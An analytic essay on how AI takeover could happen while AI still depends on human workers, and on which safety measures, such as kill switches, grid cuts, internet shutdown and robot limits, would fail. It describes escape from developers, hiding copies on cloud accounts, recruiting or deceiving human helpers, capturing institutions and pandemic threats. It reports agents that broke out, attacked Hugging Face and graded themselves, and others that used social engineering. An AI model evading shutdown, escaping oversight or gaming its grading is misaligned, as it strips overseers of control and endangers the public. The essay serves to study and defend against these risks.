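# Which AI safety strategies work if AI's physical dependence on people offers no protection

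## What does AI's dependence on human workers protect us from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. AI safety researchers, who study how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, disagree about how much this dependence protects people. One of their gravest worries is a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes, whether or not anyone dies. The AI in such a scenario is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims other than those its developers and society intended.

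Some writers are reassured by AI's physical dependence, meaning its current need for human labour to power, house, repair and replace the machines it runs on. They argue that an AI that got rid of its workers would soon stop running. Others reply that an AI could gain control through persuasion, captured institutions or a pandemic long before it had its own robots, so a safety plan that relies on the lack of robots may fail early. Judging between these views requires knowing what an AI needs from people and for how long.

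### The people behind the machines

A chatbot needs specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), to do the arithmetic behind each answer. Data centres hold thousands of these chips and need cooling and uninterrupted electricity. The electricity comes from an outside grid, where operators run the power plants and repair crews replace failed parts with new ones made by factory workers.

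The chips themselves wear out. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. Replacing one requires a long supply chain, which Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, traces back to mining. Miners dig high-purity quartz, manufacturers turn it into silicon wafers, and lithography machines, which print circuits with light, turn the wafers into chips. Builders then construct the data centres and the power sources that supply them. AI Impacts notes that only a few firms, spread around the world, can do each step. Their engineers hold much of the knowledge and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

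Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she gauges how complete the dependence is by asking how far output would fall if every human were removed from a sector of the economy. In every major sector the answer is 100%, and always has been. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but with no farmers at all they would sit idle and everyone would starve. Cotra calls the point where the loss first drops below 100% "adequacy", when machines alone can just about keep some production going. She thinks AI research may reach it within a couple of years. She expects the making and powering of AI to reach it later, because that requires physical work in mines, chip factories and power stations.

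### Why killing everyone would be suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The AI Impacts post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* responds that both sides can lose such a conflict ("TAI" is transformative AI, a system powerful enough to remake society). An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would kill the people who run its power grid and make its chips. The power would presumably fail long before the chips wore out, since power plants need attention every day.

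AI Impacts considers four objections. One is that a clever enough AI might work out all the missing skills by itself. It might, but it could be confident of them only after testing them, and an AI that killed people before doing so would risk its future on untried skills. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce that risk but not remove it, because people with such hands still have to learn each trade.

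If the AI practised beforehand, AI Impacts argues, people would have a much better chance of noticing. It is very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its aims, but far easier to see that it has started manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid.

The AI might instead try to enslave the skilled workers, or persuade them to keep everything going, until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts concedes that this would work if all the relevant people cooperated. But those people live all over the world and may not share an ideology, so winning them all over looks much harder than winning over a small, selected group.

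The remaining objection is that an AI might not mind dooming itself. But the usual reason to expect an AI to kill people is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different long-term goals will all seek resources and control because these help with almost any goal. Survival does too, so such agents would also try to survive. The suicide argument would not apply to an AI without long-term goals, but that AI would also have much less reason to seize everything. AI Impacts leaves the question open, since some humans do commit murder-suicide.

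I think the argument holds against the scenario it was meant to address, sudden extermination by an AI that still runs on our power grid. But readers have found limits to it. One pointed out that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant could also foresee this problem and would secure its independence first. Another expected the easiest path to independence to involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. Both readers accept that an AI would not exterminate people until it could do without them.

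A third reader described a different gap in this protection. A successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody set up to play the part of a destroyer of humanity, could hack and trick its way into control of a large share of the world's computing, communications and power. It could do enormous damage and find out only when it needed maintenance that nobody was left to do it. Fear of its own destruction restrains an AI only if the AI plans well enough to see the danger, and a system could be capable of great harm before it can plan that well.

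### How long will the dependence last?

Cotra calls the end point self-sufficient AI. She means a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain the industry. This set would be self-sufficient if, were every human to die at once, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". To do that, the systems would have to repair and eventually replace their own infrastructure, expand it, find new materials when old sources ran out, and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

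The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI could do. An AI clever enough to run the power stations might still not meet it if humans went on staffing them out of habit. Cotra considers this a strength of her definition, because she expects the companies involved to automate as fast as they can and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will within ten.

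Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has long covered self-driving cars, thinks this is far too fast. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance of AI self-sufficiency within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's first doubt is about the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and moves very precisely. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Dancing looks harder but is easier for a robot because it is mostly physics. Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, and Cotra suspects that these are of little use mainly because of their poor "brains" rather than their bodies. If so, better AI would make existing bodies useful quite suddenly.

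Lee is at least as worried about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to him about to be everywhere six years before the debate. The company has grown a great deal since, but they still aren't. Even after someone builds a humanoid that can do everything a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. He also expects most jobs to keep going to simpler machines, with a specialised robot doing nearly all of the work and a person doing the last 1%.

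Lee's third reason is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that firms will train AI on this knowledge, because relieving the bottleneck in chip production is profitable. She adds that a generally intelligent AI could do a new task badly at first and then improve by trial and error. She also thinks it possible that superintelligent systems could do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee grants that enough smart AI would probably find a way, though perhaps only after decades.

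Much of the disagreement is about whether today's humanoid robots are the start of a trend. Cotra asked Lee whether we should extrapolate if the robots' bodies were good enough and output doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable once it starts, but said that progress in reliability is not.

### Robots in late 2026

Lee said that a rapid take-off in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would change his mind. Humanoid shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the figure a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Other counts range from about 19,100, in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), to nearly 25,000, reported by the research firm IDC.

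Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the full year. If output then doubled annually, factories would be making 100 million humanoids a year around 2037, which is close to Cotra's date and well before Lee's. This calculation assumes that the robots are useful and keep working, and the evidence on both points is mixed.

Counterpoint estimates that over 60% of the humanoids went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. TechNode reports that more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. The figures may differ because TechNode counts shop guides and rented performers as commercial. Either way, the total number of humanoids is better established than the amount of useful work they do.

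The humanoid robots that work in factories do simple jobs. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese bearing plant where 15 robots load parts with a success rate above 98%, after about 15,000 practice grasps. Each loading cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. The same article estimates that humanoids are at least eight years away from doing wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car production. In the United States, Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports plans for up to 1,000 warehouse robots over four years, if trials succeed.

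Tesla has built most of a line meant to produce a million of its Optimus humanoids a year. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company has begun "early production" and that Elon Musk, its chief executive, expects to need a year or longer to reach the full rate. According to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, Musk also named reliability as a central obstacle, and this year's units are staying inside Tesla for testing. His remark matches Lee's point about durability, even though Musk has the most reason to play the problem down.

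Cotra's point about brains also has support. The robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 control system on tidying, towel-folding and bed-making in 30 homes that the robots had never seen. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so better learning accounts for the gain. The numbers are Figure's own and have had no independent peer review, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Robots that fail in nearly half of their household trials are also still far from able to run a power station.

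Robots have also begun to work on AI's own hardware. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes a robot at a Shanghai trade fair that plugged memory cards into running servers. A factory in the city already uses the exhibitor's card-installing system. People might well notice an AI practising the work of its supply chain, as AI Impacts argues they would, but see nothing odd in it, because companies are paying for that practice and showing it off at trade fairs.

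### Extinction and control

Both forecasts concern when AI could survive without any people, and so when killing everyone would no longer doom the AI too. A takeover could come earlier. In the post that defines self-sufficiency, Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. They might also reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret. She concludes that nobody should wait for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

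Lee is much more sceptical about robots but grants something similar. Cotra asked him about a weaker milestone, in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces do the manual work while an AI tells them what to do. He agreed that this could come a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. An AI could then make all the high-level decisions for a whole society, provided people were willing to do the physical work. But he rejected Cotra's figure of a thousand workers. He thought the total would be in the tens of millions, because someone has to be at each particular site, such as a mine in Chile, a telephone pole or a crawl space where a cable runs. He also hoped that people would not put up with this arrangement.

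AI's dependence on human workers would protect us only if those workers knew that something had gone wrong and stopped work together. An AI would find it very hard to persuade tens of millions of people one by one, which is the difficulty AI Impacts had in mind. But the people who run the grid and the chip factories already work for wages, and nobody had to persuade them of a view about who should govern.

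Dependence on human workers gives us only limited protection, even against mass killing. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, roughly 1% of humanity or less. The true figure may be much higher, since those workers need farmers, doctors and teachers of their own. Even then, an AI would not need everyone alive, and its physical dependence would give it no reason to spare the people it didn't need.

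The number of people AI depends on should also fall as automation spreads. Cotra wants somebody to map AI's whole supply chain, count the people it cannot do without and track that count over time. Once the count is down to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep AI running. Lee, when asked for an estimate, said he did not know whether the number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

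## How could an AI gain control while people still do the physical work?

An AI could control a world it couldn't run by itself, as long as people kept working. Paul Christiano (2026), who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defines a takeover without specifying who would do physical work such as repairing power lines. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he describes AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots" as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

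The text comes from the Hinton Lectures, which Christiano gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. Recordings of all three are on the AI Safety Foundation's page, *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026). He sees a high risk of takeover within three years, and a roughly even chance of it if companies built AI in the fastest, easiest way they could. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In mid-November he said that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

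These figures don't come from a model. Christiano calls any such number a subjective opinion, and his own has changed a lot in two months. His account of how a takeover would happen is easier to examine, because each step in it could fail. An AI might work through people it persuades, pays, deceives or threatens. It might work through institutions that hand it decisions or fall under its control. Or it might use a pandemic, or the threat of one. A real attempt would probably mix these routes, and all of them require the AI to act in the world without a body.

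### Acting without a body

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI with an internet connection can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. It can get people to do the rest by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could also take over robots by hacking, or companies might put it in charge of them. But Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might not need robots at all.

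Their examples are modest. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back, although the model had made no effort to recruit them. Another language model drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. Signing a petition or turning up for a parade takes little effort and carries little risk, so neither case shows that people would take serious risks for an AI. They do show that a system can accidentally prompt people to act.

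The AI would not have to be brilliant if enough copies of it were running. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose an AI could do anything a person can do from a computer, and no more. Cotra's earlier estimates of the computation needed for training and running imply that the chips used to train such a system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more chips and multiply further. Humanity would face the equivalent of a large country of skilled workers, all online and all working to one plan. The argument depends on the copies working together, because if many of them worked for people instead, the numbers would no longer favour a takeover.

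Every copy also runs on a chip in some building, where somebody could switch it off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, describes how an AI could avoid this in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). It could run on a cloud provider's machines, either by paying for the service or by hiding in the account of a customer who hadn't noticed, and its developer could then no longer turn it off. The AI would still depend on human technicians, but they would see an ordinary customer and have no reason to shut it down.

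### Through people

According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), Christiano described an AI that first gains control of a firm, then spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, with each gain making the next one easier. To succeed, the AI has to escape its developer's notice, get money or something else to offer helpers, and find helpers in important positions who won't expose it too early. Its side then has to grow strong enough that governments cannot undo what has happened.

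AI agents have already taken the first of these steps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test got out onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, to learn more about how OpenAI was grading them. El Diario de Sonora reports that in less than a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high marks. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) add in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents in a similar incident at Anthropic used social engineering (manipulating people into giving help or access).

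Not everyone sees this as the start of a takeover. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did exactly what their training rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack negligence. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but without the ambition to take over and without treating humans as obstacles. These readings are compatible, because an AI has still escaped even if carelessness let it out.

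Whether such an incident would grow matters more. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people disagree with Christiano on this point, and lists ways the process could stop. The agents might collect their reward and lose interest in further control, they might decide that continuing was too risky, or people might notice while the damage was still reversible.

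Christiano argues that people who noticed an AI gaining control might not agree on what was happening. In his second lecture, he said that an AI could set people with conflicting goals against one another (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then took drastic action to shut the AI down, ordinary people would not know whether the trouble came from the AI, from a government abusing AI or from the technology companies.

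Physical dependence barely hinders the early part of this route. Escaping, earning money, spreading confusion and recruiting a few hundred useful people all happen online. The dependence makes the end harder, because an AI that ruled openly would still need tens of millions of people to turn up for work, and some would strike or sabotage the machines. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid open conflict, keep paying wages and let people believe that humans are in charge. Hidden control would be safer for us than a war, but harder to detect.

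The strongest doubt concerns weapons. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026), a former company commander in the US military, argues that an AI that wanted to defeat an army would have to seize the army's equipment, build its own, or get the army to stand down. The United States has about 750 bases abroad and more than two million troops. Most of their equipment is guarded, has a human operator and is not connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for around $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and vehicles, and says that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

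He grants that an AI could overcome any single obstacle but thinks it is unlikely to overcome them all. The arithmetic partly supports him. If five steps were independent and each had an even chance, all five would succeed about 3% of the time. With an 80% chance each, the figure would be about a third. But the steps are probably not independent, since a system that could fool its developer would also be better at recruiting helpers. There may also be many attempts, although each failure would warn people.

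Steckler's point about equipment is convincing against an AI that tries to seize the helicopters, but less so against one that only needs them to stay on the ground. He himself lists the possibility that leaders, threatened or persuaded, order their forces to stand down and the forces comply. The outcome would then depend on whether soldiers obeyed, as it has in many human coups.

### Through institutions

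An AI could gain control without persuading anyone if organisations handed it decisions as part of ordinary business. Control could even pass to AI systems step by step without an attack, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. In either case, organisations would have to come to rely on AI for important decisions, and their staff would have to lose the ability to check those decisions or make them without help. The systems would then have to pursue something other than what people want, and people who objected would have to be unable to take the decisions back.

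An AI would most likely start gaining control inside an AI company. In Cotra's version, which Steckler quotes, developers hand more and more work to agents until a rogue group of agents controls both the company and the design of future AI. By then, she writes, governments and armies may depend fully on those systems. Christiano expects much of AI development to become "extremely hard" for people to follow, so that they will need AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He also pointed to the risk of not using the systems when rival firms and countries do. Because of that pressure, developers could hand over the work without anyone deceiving them.

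In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith notes that nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries runs on software. He expects AI to write all of that software before long. A hostile AI could then stop the machines with a bad update, and people would begin to starve within weeks. By that time there might be too few human programmers to repair the damage. Smith cites an Anthropic experiment in which software developers learned a new programming tool, and those who had AI help scored 17% lower than the others on a quiz about what they had just done.

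This is not one of Smith's main worries, because he expects AI to stay divided among competing companies. If the system running the harvesters went rogue, people could probably use another system to fix them. He admits that the systems might collude, or that the rogue one might lock everyone else out.

In his example, the workers who keep AI running would also need AI to eat. This mutual dependence protects both sides from destruction, but it doesn't prevent blackmail. Shutting down all farming would ruin the AI too, by starving the people who run its grid. It could still stop farming briefly in one region without ruining itself, and the threat of another stoppage might be enough to extract concessions from a government.

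An AI might also capture a government deliberately. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, describes an AI that secretly advises a winning candidate or stages a military coup. The AI rules through human figureheads, because nobody would knowingly accept being ruled by it. It then builds up robots for about a year, when the country is most exposed to outside attack. Taking a second country would be harder because governments differ, and other AIs might take countries of their own in the meantime.

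In that plan, the AI's physical dependence on people determines when it could do without them and forces a long, conspicuous building programme, but it does not delay the seizure of control itself. The post accepts that an AI could control the world without robots and without killing anyone, by enslaving people. Civil servants, police officers and power-plant crews would keep doing their jobs under what looked to them like a legitimate government.

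The best reason for doubt is that large institutions change slowly. Steckler gives examples from the armed forces. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in nuclear command until 2019. The drones it now calls AI-enabled mostly have human pilots and use narrow software rather than general-purpose models. These examples are good evidence that armies will not soon hand control to AI, but much weaker evidence about software companies, which make money by automating quickly, or about the politicians who give armies their orders.

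### Through a pandemic

In 2023 Smith argued that language models could not destroy humanity because they could only talk. They would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach someone how to do it. He now says he failed to foresee that they would write and run software with little human help. A robot uprising still seems years away to him, because robotics is rudimentary and AI will keep needing people to act for it in the physical world. His first worry is a terrorist who uses AI to automate expert biological work. He listed this danger in 2023 but now takes it much more seriously, because he expects competition to push people out of the laboratory process wherever that saves money.

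Smith says that he is not a biologist and does not know whether such an attack is possible. Trials of how much AI helps people with laboratory work only partly answer that question. Somebody would have to obtain a dangerous pathogen and release it, and the outbreak would have to spread faster than the response could contain it. The AI would not need its own robots for any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory. To take over, though, the AI would also have to control whatever is left afterwards.

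An AI that depended on people for physical work would hurt itself by causing a pandemic, because the pandemic would kill grid operators and chip engineers along with everyone else, and many survivors would stay at home. The AI might try to protect the workers it needed, but it would be very hard to protect tens of millions of people in advance without anyone asking why. An outbreak mild enough to spare the workforce would also leave governments in place.

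People disagree about how quickly the machines would fail without humans. Some expect the grid to collapse within days and generators to break down within weeks or months, leaving robots and chips without power or spare parts. Others imagine a single very capable AI running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. It collects more chips and panels from empty houses and builds more robots out of scrap, with no need to hurry. Solar panels can last for decades, so the failure of the grid would not stop it.

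The solar-panel story shows that some possible AIs could survive mass human death. But it assumes robots far more capable than today's, and the AI's survival would depend on a recovery it had never tried. The forum post's own plan avoids that risk by using biological weapons only after the robots are in place.

Physical dependence does not remove the danger in three cases. One is coercion. An AI that threatened to release a pathogen might get what it wanted without killing anybody, and so keep its workers. Governments could not be sure that the AI would see carrying out the threat as suicide, and a small chance of a catastrophe may be enough to make a government give in. Nuclear deterrence relies on similar doubts. The AI would still have to convince people that it had the weapon, which would alert the world to the danger.

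An AI might also not care about its own survival. The forum post notes that an AI could kill everyone, itself included, without any robots. It might be following a destructive instruction, as ChaosGPT was, or it might care only about the near future. Christiano worries that training produces systems that want high scores. A system that wanted only a high score today would have little reason to care whether anyone was making chips in five years. Such a catastrophe would not be a takeover as defined here, since nobody would be left in control.

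The remaining case is Smith's, in which a person uses AI as a tool to attack. Whether the AI could outlive its workers doesn't matter to someone who wants to destroy humanity. The danger therefore exists even if the AI has no aims of its own, and aligning the AI to obey its user would not remove it.

The strongest reason to doubt that an AI could gain control through a pandemic is that the pandemic would destroy what the AI needs. The doubt about a pandemic as a catastrophe alone is whether AI can replace the skill and physical testing that biological work requires. Smith asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, about this, and it answered that AI speeds up the work but does not yet remove the need for experiments, though a chatbot's opinion is weak evidence.

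The table sets out the three routes side by side.

| Route | Steps that must succeed | What physical dependence makes harder | What it leaves untouched | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Escape notice; get money; recruit helpers in key positions; avoid exposure; grow too strong for governments to reverse | Ruling openly, because tens of millions of workers could strike or sabotage | Escape, fundraising, recruiting a small group, spreading confusion | Soldiers control the weapons, most of which are offline, and unlikely steps compound |
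| Institutions | Organisations rely on AI; staff lose the ability to check or replace it; its aims diverge from theirs; objectors cannot take decisions back | Getting rid of people after the capture, which requires a long and visible building programme | The handover itself, loss of skills, rule through human figureheads | Large institutions, armies above all, adopt new technology slowly, and rival AIs may help people |
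| Pandemic | Somebody obtains and releases a pathogen; it outruns the response; the AI controls what remains | Surviving the deaths of its own workers | Threats, attacks by an AI indifferent to survival, attacks by people using AI | Mass death defeats an AI that needs workers, and AI may not replace laboratory skill |

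## Which safety measures work only because AI lacks robots and industry?

Many plans for stopping a dangerous AI end with a person doing something that the AI cannot physically prevent, such as cutting a cable or refusing to repair a generator. But an AI that works through people or institutions can get others to act physically on its behalf.

Analysts can find measures with this weakness by listing the steps that must all succeed for a measure to work. Wherever a step assumes that the AI has no hands, they can assume instead that it has as many human helpers as it can pay, persuade or deceive, and check whether the step still holds. For example, a company might let only technicians inside the building connect a server to the internet. This rule stops an AI acting alone, but the AI could get around it by bribing one technician.

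A dependent measure fails once an AI has enough willing or deceived human helpers. An independent measure works the same whether or not the AI has robots or helpers. A partly dependent measure weakens as the AI gains helpers but remains somewhat useful. These classes concern takeover. Extermination differs because human helpers cannot keep an AI's machines running after everyone has died.

It also matters how many helpers an AI would need, and where. A measure that one technician can defeat is much weaker than one that fails only if ten million workers cooperate with the AI, even if both work only because AI lacks robots and industry. The test assumes the AI can recruit the people it needs, so it shows what a measure relies on but not how likely that recruitment is.

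### Switching off the data centres

The obvious response to a dangerous AI is to switch it off. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), it would require developers of powerful AI to keep the technical means to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down their models. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use these controls, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Any such switch works only if somebody notices the danger, somebody with authority decides to act, the operators obey, and no copy of the AI is running elsewhere.

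Loss of control is already hard to detect. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to it or on the best warning signs. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently when tested. A human helper would make detection harder, because an AI hiding among a cloud provider's customers would then have a real person's name on the contract.

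Officials may not know whom to stop even when everybody can see an attack. In an exercise from the *Infinite Potential* series by RAND, an American research organisation, players acted as the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. Cotra suggests watching for an AI that takes steps towards self-sufficiency. That would be a useful sign, but an AI willing to rule through people might not take such steps until it was already in control.

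A few well-placed helpers could do the most for an AI by influencing the decision to switch it off. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company hands much of its research to an AI. The AI produces one breakthrough after another and wins the executives' trust. It also helps its allies argue persuasively that colleagues who want stronger safeguards should not have power. When the safety team asks for a pause, the leadership refuses, arguing that a less careful rival would get there first. The AI needs only a handful of people to block the pause, and they may believe they are acting responsibly.

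A government could overrule executives who side with the AI, and there is a partial precedent. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, the US government used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate American users from the rest, so it disabled access for everyone. The case is weak evidence of what would happen if executives sided with the AI, because the government was worried about people misusing the models and the company complied.

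Cutting the electricity would be slower than it sounds. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it swiftly within the law. If the firms did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. A British proposal, described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, would give ministers a clear power to close data centres, but operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge the order in the High Court. Those safeguards protect the public from a government that abuses this power, but they would also give an operator deceived by the AI more time before a shutdown.

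The operators also have to obey a shutdown order. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Officials who cut the grid would still need somebody inside the building to stop the generators. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide on a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out. The British proposal does better than most on this, since it would require data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills.

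The last step is the weakest. As Vox points out, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and a rogue AI would try to copy itself to more. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the British government gave a similar reason in September for rejecting a kill switch, saying that blocking a system in Britain would do little if it remained available abroad. One person's help may be enough to get a copy out. In another scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a company insider helps a foreign state steal a model, and nobody can get it back. Wasil and colleagues want the government to secure a dangerous model's files within 48 hours of the first warning signs.

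Steckler's point about compounding steps counts against the defenders here. If each of the four steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole shutdown would work about 41% of the time. Drills and clear laws would raise those odds, but an AI with allies in the right offices would lower the odds of several steps at once.

Shutdown is therefore a dependent measure, and a few dozen helpers might be enough to defeat it. It is still well worth having early on. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power when a moderately dangerous system was running on hardware they could identify. At that stage the AI would probably have few allies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that a government could use a shutdown law quickly even then. He told Reason that companies might only meet the legal minimum "as opposed to competing on safety". These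 are reasons to write the law well, because officials would have to improvise without one.

### If copies are already everywhere

Once an AI has spread around the world, switching off one building achieves little. Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines three responses that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice. He assumes the AI can function without human maintainers, which makes it a harder opponent than the one discussed so far. He leaves out local power cuts, though he thinks they would probably be better wherever officials know the targets.

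One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At peak strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components. But a windowless metal-sided building would weaken the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar shielding. Each warhead would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. The attack would also cripple power grids, and crews rushing to restore electricity to hospitals and homes might restore it to the AI's surviving servers too. Other nuclear states could easily mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

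Shutting down the internet would not delete the AI, but it could stop copies from spreading and working together. Vermeer considers several ways to do it:

- **Address records.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would go on working for about a day. A capable AI could simply store the numbers.
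- **Routing.** The largest network operators could stop telling other networks how to reach them. The United States would have to control nearly all of these operators at the same moment, and most of them are probably foreign.
- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would remain.

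Any of these would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. People would then have to hunt down the remaining copies of the AI without the internet, while its helpers could still move copies on hard drives.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are somewhat more likely to work, but he calls them highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would multiply on computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI and remove it. Its makers could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But a tool strong enough to win might need as much independence as the rogue AI, and people might then lose control of it too.

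All three options look like last resorts. Vermeer concludes that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis so they can respond both locally and together, and that preventing such a crisis matters most.

### Limits on robots

If people are safe because AI has no robots, one possible measure is to keep AI from getting them. A reader of Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, proposed banning robots dexterous enough to repair power lines or replace failing servers. Another reader thought it would be enough to forbid controlling repair robots over the internet. An on-site operator could supervise up to ten of them, which would keep a person involved at a tolerable price. The first reader replied that inspectors can spot human-level dexterity far more easily than a hidden wireless connection, but accepted that a ban would be hugely expensive and would have to hold worldwide despite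 strong incentives to cheat.

A cheaper version is to steer designs towards specialised machines. According to The Sociable, a RAND paper from April 2025 recommended this, along with a ban on combinations of capabilities that pose excessive risks. Lee expects specialised robots to do most of the work anyway, so this policy would partly match what the market already favours.

These limits defend against takeover only if an AI without capable robots cannot get physical work done. But human helpers can do that work for it, and the on-site operator is one more person an AI could pay or fool.

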